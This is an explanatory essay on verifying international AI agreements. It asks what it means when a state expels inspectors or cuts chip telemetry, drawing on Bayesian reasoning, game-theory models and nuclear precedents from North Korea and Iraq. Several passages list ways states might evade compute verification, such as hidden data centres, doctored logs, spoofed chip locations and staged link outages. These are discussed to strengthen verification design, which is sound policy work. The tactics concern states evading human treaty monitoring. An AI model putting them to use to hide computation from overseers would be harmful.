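# Loss of verification access as a warning signal in AI agreements

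## What inspectors and chip monitors see, and what their loss removes

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit how far states develop artificial intelligence. Because rival states would not trust each other to comply, the proposals depend on verification access, which is the ability of another state or an international body to check compliance through on-site inspectors, monitoring devices or exchanged data. A government can expel the inspectors, unplug the devices or stop sending the data while insisting that it still complies. The other parties must then decide what to conclude and how to respond.

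The effect of losing verification access depends largely on what the access had been showing and how much of that outsiders can still see. Nobody has had to work this out for AI yet. The practical experience comes from nuclear and missile treaties, and verification for AI consists almost entirely of designs.

### Breakout, and why the proposals count chips

Arms controllers use the word breakout for an open or hidden dash to build what an agreement forbids, fast enough to finish before others can stop it. Breakout time is how long that dash takes from its start. In the nuclear case, analysts usually mean the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The nearest AI equivalent is the time a state would need for a forbidden training run. Researchers measure the size of such runs in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip, so a rough estimate is a single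 division:

breakout time ≈ FLOP the run needs ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains)

Suppose an agreement forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (round numbers, only for illustration). A state with 100,000 such chips in one place would reach the limit in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A state with 5,000 would need about 230 days. If the other parties take a month to notice and agree on a response, the first state will have reached the limit more than two weeks earlier, while the second will still be more than six months away.

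Two developments could shorten these times without anyone buying more chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes as a precaution that developers will soon be able to train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. The time for twenty sites of 5,000 chips each would then return to twelve days. The paper also assumes that better algorithms will keep raising what the same amount of computing can achieve. A FLOP limit that looked cautious when the parties signed it may therefore no longer be cautious later.

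Most proposals would monitor computing power. AI development needs data, algorithms and chips, and only the chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, seal or film. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips in preference to searching for secret data centres, because hidden buildings may be hard to find while the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. The draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would also track chips, to check compliance with its limits in FLOP.

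### Inspectors on site

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, cites the arrangement as a very simple case of inspection, with one gate to watch and one banned object to look for.

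The data-centre version would be similar at first. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and put up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart think states could start immediately, since this needs no new technology, only permission to enter. Inspectors would learn how many chips there are, of what type and where, but much less about what the chips are doing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

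A host state can end inspections by refusing visas or denying entry to a site. War can end them too, as it did in Iran in June 2025. Inspections can also decline gradually, without any decision by the inspected state, if inspectors leave for better-paid work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. An AI inspectorate that can't keep its staff would make fewer and worse visits.

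Once inspectors leave, the other parties fall back on national technical means, their own remote monitoring by satellite and signals collection. Cold War treaties protected this monitoring. The treaty database used by Andersson Sundén and colleagues contains ten clauses against interfering with it and seven bans on concealment, all in two-party treaties. Satellites would still show a data centre, its power lines and any new construction. Harack and colleagues think such unilateral methods reveal the broad outline of a state's activity, such as its investment in computing and power, but are of limited use for learning which computations it runs.

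Power use has the same limit, since a hall that draws its full load is busy but could be doing any kind of work. Scher and Thiergart expect that inferring the kind of work from electricity consumption would be difficult if a state is trying to hide it, though perhaps feasible if the host first grants temporary access to its code, giving analysts labelled examples for comparison. They are more hopeful about whistleblower programmes and interviews, which have strong precedents and can bear on almost any claim, including claims about models and chip production. Interviews would probably stop when the inspectors leave, but whistleblowers can still get messages out, at greater risk.

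### Telemetry from chips and data centres

Chip telemetry is data sent from AI chips, or from the data centres that house them, showing where the chips are or what they are doing.

Checking a chip's location is the easier half of monitoring. Servers at known places send a signal to the chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a one-millisecond round trip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Each chip signs its reply with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the weak point, because anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place. The method's advantages are that nobody has to enter the building and the reply need reveal only the chip's general location.

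*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes one fairly detailed design for checking what the chips are doing. Small devices called taps would copy the traffic between machines from the data centre's network cables. The operator would keep the traffic, and the verifying state would receive only hashes, short digital fingerprints from which it can't reconstruct the traffic. Later the verifier would pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to load the matching records into a sealed computer. That computer would release only the answer to a question both sides had agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work was training or ordinary use.

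An operator who removed the taps would give himself away, because the fingerprints would stop arriving. To cheat unnoticed, he would have to disable the taps and forge fingerprints that pass later checks. Unlike telemetry, periodic visits leave gaps that everyone accepts as normal. But a fault or a cut cable can also interrupt telemetry, and according to the working draft, a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was an evasion attempt or a stray cosmic ray.

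Telemetry from inside the data centre is probably the hardest of the three kinds of access for outsiders to replace. A satellite can confirm that the hall still stands and draws power, but not what the chips inside are computing. Inspectors could make up part of the loss if the host still admits them, and Scher and Thiergart think that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If a state cuts telemetry and expels inspectors in the same week, the others have very little evidence of what the chips are computing, which is what they most want to know.

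### Exchanged declarations

A declaration is a state's own account of its data centres, chips and large training runs. It proves nothing by itself, but it matters because evidence from inspections and chip monitoring can contradict it.

Scher and Thiergart describe how this might work. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did, and the verifier checks samples by rerunning some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. With the earlier round numbers, 10,000 chips running for thirty days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier has confirmed 7 million, the remaining 200,000 could have produced about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than one percent of the forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart warn that, for most verification methods, showing that too few chip-hours are left over is far from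 trivial.

Declarations are the easiest form of access to cut off, because a government only has to stop submitting them. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that Russia announced in 2023 that it would no longer share information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. A government may also fail to declare something because it doesn't know about it. According to a commentary in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the leading companies in the United States and China do not currently give their governments the information needed for even an exchange about AI accidents, and no federal law requires the American companies to.

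When declarations stop, inspectors can still count and taps can still record, but there is no longer a baseline to compare their findings against. Without a current list of declared sites, satellite images of a hall full of chips can show that the building exists, but not that a declaration was false.

### When the monitoring stops

How much a state gains by cutting access depends on whether its chips stop when monitoring is lost (fail-closed) or keep running (fail-open). If each fail-closed chip needs a new code from the inspectorate every fourteen days, for example, a government that expels the inspectorate has at most two weeks of computing left. The network taps described above would probably be fail-open because they only record traffic, so the servers would keep training after the taps were removed.

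Fourteen days is too long for the codes to last, because the state with 100,000 chips needed only twelve days for its forbidden run. The codes would have to expire much sooner than that to protect anyone. Scher and Thiergart mention a related but harsher measure, an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering.

An interruption also damages the record of the past. Inspectors call an unbroken record of monitored items "continuity of knowledge", and once it breaks, they have to establish the inventory again. The method that Scher and Thiergart propose for chips depends on this continuity, because it involves locating every chip once and then keeping it under watch. Suppose a camera over a hall of 10,000 chips goes dark for three weeks, and afterwards an inspector counts 10,000 chips. The operator might have sent 2,000 to a hidden site and filled the racks with substitutes, and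 the inspector can't tell from the count alone. The count also doesn't show what the chips computed during the gap, but the hall could have done at most about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three weeks, under a fifth of the forbidden run. A gap at a small site may therefore be tolerable, while a gap of the same length at a site ten times larger is not.

### What exists in December 2026

No AI agreement in force lets one state inspect another's data centres.

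When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any mechanism for verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks pointed out. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side, and they are almost identical apart from that term. In mid-November the notification channel was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cited Reuters.

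The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. More ambitious arrangements look distant. In his speech in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

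In the United States, a voluntary White House accord commits AI companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but Delo's commentary notes that it includes no duty to notify regulators and no reporting deadlines. The accord gives Washington little information that it could pass on to Beijing.

Chip location checks have moved furthest. The Chip Security Act, a bill to curb the smuggling of advanced chips to China, would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them. By early December congressional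 leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Nvidia has said it will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The bill has weaknesses even for its own purpose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which disclaims any legal expertise, examines the version that a House committee passed in March and finds that on-site audits are only one option among several. The audits need only be "periodic", which may give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and the government would have up to a year after enactment to impose any mechanism. For an agreement between rivals, a bigger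 gap is that the requirement applies to chips that leave the United States, and the warnings go to the American government. A treaty partner would want the same data about chips in U.S. states such as Virginia and Texas.

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more testing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean switching data centres off and relying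 on inspectors and satellites until the tools are ready.

Losing the inspectors would matter less to the other parties under a treaty that shuts down large data centres than under one that lets them run. A large data centre drawing full power would already be a violation, and other states would have a fair chance of spotting it from outside. Small hidden sites would be harder to detect, and to find them the parties would depend on having kept track of the chips.

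## How much a loss of access proves

When a government expels inspectors or a monitoring link goes dead, the other parties know for certain only that their access has ended. How much more likely they should now consider a breakout depends on how often access ends for other reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the increase.

### Updating on a cut

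In words, the chance that a state is breaking out, once its partners have lost access, equals the share of all such losses that come from states breaking out. In symbols, with B for a breakout and C for a cut in access:

P(B | C) = P(C | B) × P(B) ÷ [P(C | B) × P(B) + P(C | not B) × P(not B)]

P(B) is the prior, the estimated chance of a breakout before anyone noticed a cut in access. P(C | B) is the chance that a breakout leads to a cut, and P(C | not B) is the chance that verification access to a compliant state is lost anyway, through a fault, a dispute or a war.

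Suppose, using invented numbers, that a breakout occurs in 2% of months, that monitors lose access in half of those months, and that a compliant state's link fails in 1% of months. Over 10,000 months, there would be 200 breakouts, which produce 100 losses of access, and 9,800 compliant months, which produce 98. A loss of access therefore raises the chance of a breakout that month from 2% to about 50%.

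The size of that jump depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a party is cheating than if it is not. Here the ratio is 50% divided by 1%, or 50. Multiplying the odds of cheating before the cut (2 to 98) by 50 gives the odds afterwards (100 to 98).

Now suppose a war raises innocent failures to 30% of months, because shells hit power lines and nobody can repair the cables. The compliant months then produce 2,940 cuts, so the 100 cuts from breakouts are only about 3% of the total. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 50 to less than 2. War may also make a government more likely to break out. If it raises the prior to 10%, 1,000 breakouts produce 500 cuts, the other 9,000 months produce 2,700, and about 16% of cuts come from breakouts. Most of that 16% comes from the war, since the partners already had reason to put the chance of a breakout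 at 10% before the cut.

The wartime figures don't account for shells hitting a cheat's cables too. If 30% of links fail whatever the owner intends, a breakout would coincide with a cut about 65% of the time, and the two answers become 4% and 19%. The correction is small because most failures would still be innocent.

A month without a cut in access is some evidence against a breakout. In the peacetime example, it lowers the chance of one only from 2% to 1%, because half of all breakouts leave the monitors running. This calculation leaves aside whatever the monitors record.

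Nobody knows these rates for AI, and the nuclear cases are few and mixed. North Korea was pursuing a bomb when it expelled inspectors in 2002, while Iraq obstructed them after suspending its weapons programmes. People who disagree about what a cut proves mostly disagree about P(C | not B), especially about whether a state with nothing to hide would ever end access on purpose.

### Why silence looks damning

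An argument from economics implies that a compliant party would almost never cut off access. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10 and any seller can prove it for free. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would show the proof and get a higher price. The silent sellers would then average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would show proof as well. This continues until only the sellers with the worst goods stay silent, and buyers are right to assume their goods are bad. Milgrom wrote in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

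The same reasoning is easy to apply to a treaty. Inspectors can confirm that a compliant state is keeping its commitments. Letting them stay is little trouble and spares the state suspicion, so only a state with a violation to hide would expel them. In terms of Bayes' rule, the probability that a compliant state deliberately cuts access, P(C | not B), is close to zero, so the likelihood ratio is very large and an expulsion is nearly conclusive evidence of a violation.

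This reasoning is sometimes right. If a state faces sanctions and could clear itself by allowing one visit to one hall, with nothing else of value revealed, a refusal is hard to explain innocently. But the argument requires that proof be free and that the recipient be unable to use it against the party that provides it. These conditions hold more often in a shop than between rivals.

The buyer must also know that the seller has proof to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a product test that occasionally gives no clear result. A seller with poor goods can then stay silent and look like a seller whose test was inconclusive, so buyers rate his goods slightly higher than they deserve. Similarly, if a monitoring link sometimes fails by itself, a cheat can cut access and make it look like a fault.

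### Why a compliant state might cut access

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) modelled two states, one of which might arm while the other watches. In each period, the first state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to invest in weapons, and the investment succeeds with some probability. Monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also help the watching state fight better by revealing targets, weak points or people to recruit.

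A deal has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discount for gains that come later, this means:

chance of exposure × reward for complying ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from being armed − cost of trying

Cheating is exposed if the arming succeeds, because in the model finished weapons become known at once, or if it fails and the monitors notice the attempt. Suppose the reward is 20, the gain 60, the cost 1 and the chance of success 10% in each period (these numbers are also invented). The expected gain from cheating is 5, so the chance of exposure must be at least 25% to deter it, and the monitors have to catch about 17% of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they have to catch 44%. A state that can arm faster needs much closer monitoring, which is a problem for AI agreements because a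 forbidden training run might take days.

The other condition sets an upper limit on monitoring, which must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They also show that without it a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because an honest state could allow full monitoring without endangering itself. In that case, a loss of access would be strong evidence of cheating.

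A state that resists inspections may be hiding weakness rather than a secret build-up. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces although it had no secret build-up to hide. Its power depended partly on other states not knowing how strong it was. The Admiralty worried that inspectors would see how far stocks of war material had dwindled, and its First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

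The United States came to a similar view during the talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In the early 1980s it proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but later concluded that it couldn't accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The final treaty included a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

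Inspectors may also be spies, as when the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Fear of spying raises P(C | not B), and a partner that dismisses it as an excuse will overestimate how much an expulsion proves.

I would not carry this too far, though.

Most of Coe and Vaynman's cases concern access that states never granted. A state that admitted inspectors judged the risk tolerable at the time, so its partners may fairly ask what has changed. Sometimes the state has a good answer, such as a war in which revealing a data centre's address could make it a target. If it has no good answer, cutting off access should count as a stronger warning. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that monitors may miss cheating but never report it falsely, so it does not cover a monitoring link that breaks by accident.

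Harack and colleagues call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Daley (2026) explains why in *Proving the Negative*. A monitor checking the size of training runs could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even the pattern of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Stored data also become more revealing as the tools for analysing them improve. A compliant state might therefore cut off telemetry that it accepted two years earlier, even though it is using its chips in the same way.

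Daley's remedy is "filterability", monitoring that separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. He regards it as conjecture whether this can work for frontier computing against a hostile state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes tests that could output only a yes or a no, like the sealed computer in the previous section. If such designs work, they would also make a deliberate cut in access better evidence of a violation, because a state would have fewer innocent reasons to switch off a monitor that reveals so little.

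### How cheats would adapt

The example assumed that half of all breakouts bring a cut. That share would probably fall once an agreement made a cut the trigger for a stated response. A careful cheat would leave the monitors running and do the forbidden work somewhere else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can close itself to monitoring, which is visible and punished at once, or cheat while staying open, which may go unnoticed for a while.

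*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to evade verification, including underground data centres, sites inside power plants, doctored logs and chips that report a false location. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues say they think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the previous section's example. They estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need two years for a run of that size. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips would need about twelve days, and no monitor would lose access.

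Suppose that under the rule only 10% of breakouts bring a cut. The trigger then catches 20 of the 200 breakouts in 10,000 months, where it would have caught 100. If the 98 innocent failures continue, a cut points to a breakout only 17% of the time. But compliant states would adapt too. Baker and colleagues note that the cost of extra investigations gives a monitored state a reason to do its part carefully. If spare cables and generators reduce innocent failures from 1% of months to 0.2%, a cut again means a breakout about half the time, though 90% of breakouts would still happen without one.

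A state planning a breakout might also let its links fail often so that its partners get used to outages. If a link fails in 10% of ordinary months and half of breakouts still involve an outage, an outage raises the chance of a breakout only to 9%.

A trigger that catches few breakouts can still be useful, because it can deter a state from misusing its declared chips. If fear of the response keeps a state's 100,000 declared chips under watch and it has to rely on 5,000 hidden ones, the previous section's forbidden run takes about 230 days instead of twelve, which gives a satellite or a whistleblower more time to reveal it. This works only if the response would be fast and severe enough to spoil a twelve-day run. The trigger also does nothing to find the hidden chips. It helps mainly with accounting for known data centres, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden ones as a separate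 task.

### Which signals are hardest to produce by accident

Some losses of access are much easier to explain as accidents than others. The table ranks four, starting with the one hardest to produce by accident.

| Signal | Could it be an accident? | Why a compliant state might do it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion order | No, a government has to decide on it | Suspected spying, or retaliation in another dispute |
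| Refused visit | Rarely: a guard misreads an order, or the site is unsafe that day | Secret military work in the same building |
| Broken seal | Sometimes: rough handling or wear | A repair that could not wait for an inspector |
| Lost data link | Often: cables, power supplies and software fail | Fear that the data reveal more than compliance |

An expulsion order proves that a government wanted the inspectors gone, but not why, and the right-hand column applies to it as much as to a lost link. Still, a signal can be strong evidence even if most cheating states never produce it. Suppose 10% of breakouts lead to an expulsion, and compliant states expel inspectors in one month in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and an expulsion raises a 2% chance of a breakout to about 67%.

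Seals rank in the middle because inspectors can examine them afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses seals with unique identifiers that show signs of tampering. Wasil and colleagues cite these seals as a precedent for inspecting AI hardware.

A government that wants to end access quietly will prefer the kinds of loss at the bottom of the table to those at the top, since a cable fault needs no announcement. A lost link is weak proof, but a deliberate cut is easiest to disguise as one, so any lost link deserves a quick inquiry even if it is too early to draw conclusions.

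Two signals are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. Suppose a dead link has a likelihood ratio of 50 and a refused visit has a ratio of 10. If the two are independent, the ratios multiply to 500, which raises a 2% chance to 91%. But if shelling has cut the cable and closed the road to the site, the refusal adds almost nothing to the evidence from the dead link.

### What the AI proposals make of a refusal

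Evidence gathered from a distance is often ambiguous. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier review by the lead author of the RAND paper, notes that satellite images can be unclear and documents from an intelligence agency can be fake. Nuclear treaties therefore often let the verifying side ask for more information, "though a state might not provide it". Some also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site at another party's request.

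A refusal at that stage is more worrying than a routine cut in access because suspicion has already raised the estimated chance of a breakout. If that chance was 10% when the request went out, and half of cheating states but only 1% of compliant ones would refuse, a refusal raises it to 85%. If 10% of compliant states would refuse, perhaps because the suspected site is a military base, it rises only to 36%.

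Baker and colleagues write in a footnote that a lack of cooperation "could be presumed to indicate a substantive violation", as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could also define it as a procedural violation. Presuming a substantive violation means inferring what the state is doing out of sight, and that inference is only as good as the likelihood ratio. Finding a procedural violation requires no such inference, because the state promised access and didn't give it. Its partners can respond to the broken promise without claiming to know about a breakout, although a response as severe as one to a breakout would then be hard to justify.

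Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that inspections may depend on the permission of the state under suspicion, and leave enforcement to future work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more specific. A state that raises a concern should receive an acknowledgement within 36 hours and a clarification within five days. Once the treaty's Executive Council calls a challenge inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

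The draft's articles on inspections, disputes and the use of force do not treat a refusal as proof of anything. The draft allows force only on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of particular articles. The article on challenge inspections is not one of them. A refusal could therefore support the use of force only as evidence of some other violation, and the draft does not specify how much it should count.

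The most powerful parties could also block an inspection without refusing access. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Under that wording, either could withhold its agreement to an inspection of its own site, and the 24-hour deadline would never start.

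## What past expulsions and suspensions turned out to mean

In three nuclear disputes, a state cut off inspectors' access and outsiders later learned, at least in part, what it had been doing. North Korea was pursuing a bomb. Iraq, which kept inspectors out for years, had no weapons stockpile left to hide. Russia stopped inspections under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and seems to have stayed at or near the agreed limits. Each time, other governments had to respond before they knew what the state was doing.

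### North Korea, 2002 to 2006

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in 1985. Its agreement to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect in 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (DPRK means North Korea). Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, it promised to freeze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Two inspectors lived at the site to monitor the freeze. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, and in November the United States and its partners stopped the oil.

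On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities, and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied that removing them unilaterally would break the safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2002). According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, North Korea answered two days later that the status of the facilities was a matter between itself and the United States, "not pursuant to any agreement" with the agency. The two sides were therefore disputing the agency's right to access before any seals were removed.

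North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December (IAEA, 2002). They then unsealed the pond that held some 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained what the IAEA called a significant amount of plutonium. On 23 and 24 December they cut most of the seals at the plant that made fuel rods and at the reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used ones. According to an IAEA account, inspectors watched staff switch off the equipment, cover the cameras and turn them to the wall, but retrieved the recordings from all 15 cameras. On 26 December the agency reported that North Korea was moving fresh fuel into the reactor. North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave the next day, and they were gone by the 31st.

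North Korea said it needed electricity because its oil deliveries had stopped. That could explain cutting the seals at the reactor, which could supply a little power, but not at the reprocessing plant, which generates none. Which seals the staff cut was therefore better evidence than how many. An AI inspectorate could look for the same kind of mismatch, for example if a government disconnects a data centre's monitors for repairs and in the same week unseals a store of idle chips that needs no repair.

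Americans drew the right conclusion almost at once. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that plutonium could be extracted from the rods within weeks, and Senator Joseph Biden said that North Korea could build "four to five additional nuclear weapons within months". He said "additional" because, as The Independent reported, American officials thought North Korea might already have several warheads. In Bayesian terms, their prior was high, so they learned little from the expulsion about whether North Korea wanted a bomb, but a good deal about when the work would start.

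The international response was slower than North Korea's nuclear work. Washington refused to negotiate under threat. On 6 January 2003 the agency's board demanded that the inspectors return. According to PBS (2003), ElBaradei told reporters that he would refer continued defiance to the Security Council, which could impose sanctions. Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. The board reported the case to the Council on 12 February, 47 days after the expulsion order. The Council discussed it on 9 April and took no action.

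In October 2003 North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the rods, and American visitors found the pond empty in January 2004. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later.

It is hard to say whether faster sanctions would have stopped the programme. The other governments had already suspended oil shipments, one of their few peaceful means of pressure, before North Korea cut the first seal. A military strike on Yongbyon risked a war in which North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. North Korea may also have made up its mind before December. The dates do show that the agency could detect and report the expulsion within days, but the body with the power to punish it had not agreed on a response beforehand and could not agree on one afterwards.

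Access at Yongbyon could never have settled the accusation that began the dispute, because the cameras monitored plutonium facilities and the accusation was about uranium enrichment. North Korea first showed American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010.

### Iraq, 1998 to 2004

UN inspectors returned to Iraq after almost four years away, a little over three weeks before North Korea cut its first seals. Their dispute with Iraq dated from 1991, when the Security Council, after the Gulf War, ordered the country to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its longer-range missiles under inspection.

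Iraq was hiding weapons when it first obstructed UN inspectors. Charles Duelfer, an American who was deputy head of the UN inspection commission from 1993, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Iraq gave the first teams minimal access and handed over only the most obvious Scud missiles and chemical weapons. Within weeks it was barring inspectors from sites known to contain weapons materials. In 1995, after a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

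But Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its hidden weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, so it could not later prove what it had destroyed. Over the following years it had less and less to hide but kept obstructing inspectors much as before. It also had a real grievance, because the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. An analyst who had learned from the early 1990s that blocked access meant hidden weapons would have been applying a rule that was no longer true.

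Iraq suspended most cooperation in August 1998, stopped the rest at the end of October, and backed down in November under threat of bombing. On 15 December the chief inspector, Richard Butler, reported that it was still not cooperating fully. The next day the UN withdrew its staff for their own safety because two members of the Security Council, the United States and Britain, were about to bomb the country. The air strikes began that day and lasted four days. Saddam did not expel the inspectors, as people often say, but Iraq then chose not to let them back. A rule that recorded only the date access ended would not distinguish the UN's withdrawal from Iraq's refusal.

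For the next four years, foreign intelligence agencies worked from old inspection findings, satellite pictures and defectors' stories. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of the agencies behind it thought Iraq was also rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission, a panel the US president set up to examine the agencies' errors, considered it natural to suspect from Saddam's behaviour that Iraq had kept some weapons. But it blamed the agencies for how they made their assessments and presented them to policymakers, who received an inference from Saddam's conduct as something close to an established fact.

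Security Council resolution 1441, which all fifteen members supported on 8 November 2002, is probably the closest precedent in the history of inspections for the clause that AI treaty drafters would have to write. It found Iraq already in breach, offered it a final opportunity to comply, and demanded immediate and unrestricted access. A false declaration combined with a failure to cooperate would count as a further breach. If Iraq interfered, the inspectors were to report it at once and the Council would meet. The text did not settle whether the Council had to vote again before anyone went to war. The United States and Britain sought a second resolution, abandoned the effort on 17 March 2003, and invaded Iraq on 20 March.

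By then Iraq had been open to inspectors for almost four months. They had made several hundred unannounced visits, and their chief, Hans Blix, told the Council in February that Iraq had nearly always let them in promptly, although many questions about old stocks remained. Iraq also destroyed about 70 missiles that exceeded the range limit. In March ElBaradei reported that his agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. Washington and London treated the gaps in Iraq's records as proof of concealment.

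Some invented numbers show why Iraq's cooperation did so little to change minds. Suppose an agency thought it 90% likely that Iraq had stockpiles, and that if it did, inspectors would still have had a 30% chance of finding nothing in four months of good access. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of 9 to 1 by 0.3, which leaves 2.7 to 1, or about 73%. A second, equally thorough and independent round would have lowered that to about 45%. So people who started out 90% sure would still have thought stockpiles likely after the first four months, and the invasion came before a second round.

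The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that Duelfer came to lead, searched Iraq from May 2003 to September 2004 and found no stockpiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* described the group's 1,500-page report as the most comprehensive of a series that had all reached that conclusion.

The group also tried to explain why Iraq had acted as if it had a great deal to hide when it had so little. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the war of the 1980s, and that his weapons had kept the Americans from pressing on beyond Kuwait in 1991. He wanted to appear disarmed so that the UN would lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to stay afraid of him. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that Duelfer told the US Senate that Saddam had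 pursued deliberate ambiguity, mainly to deter Iran.

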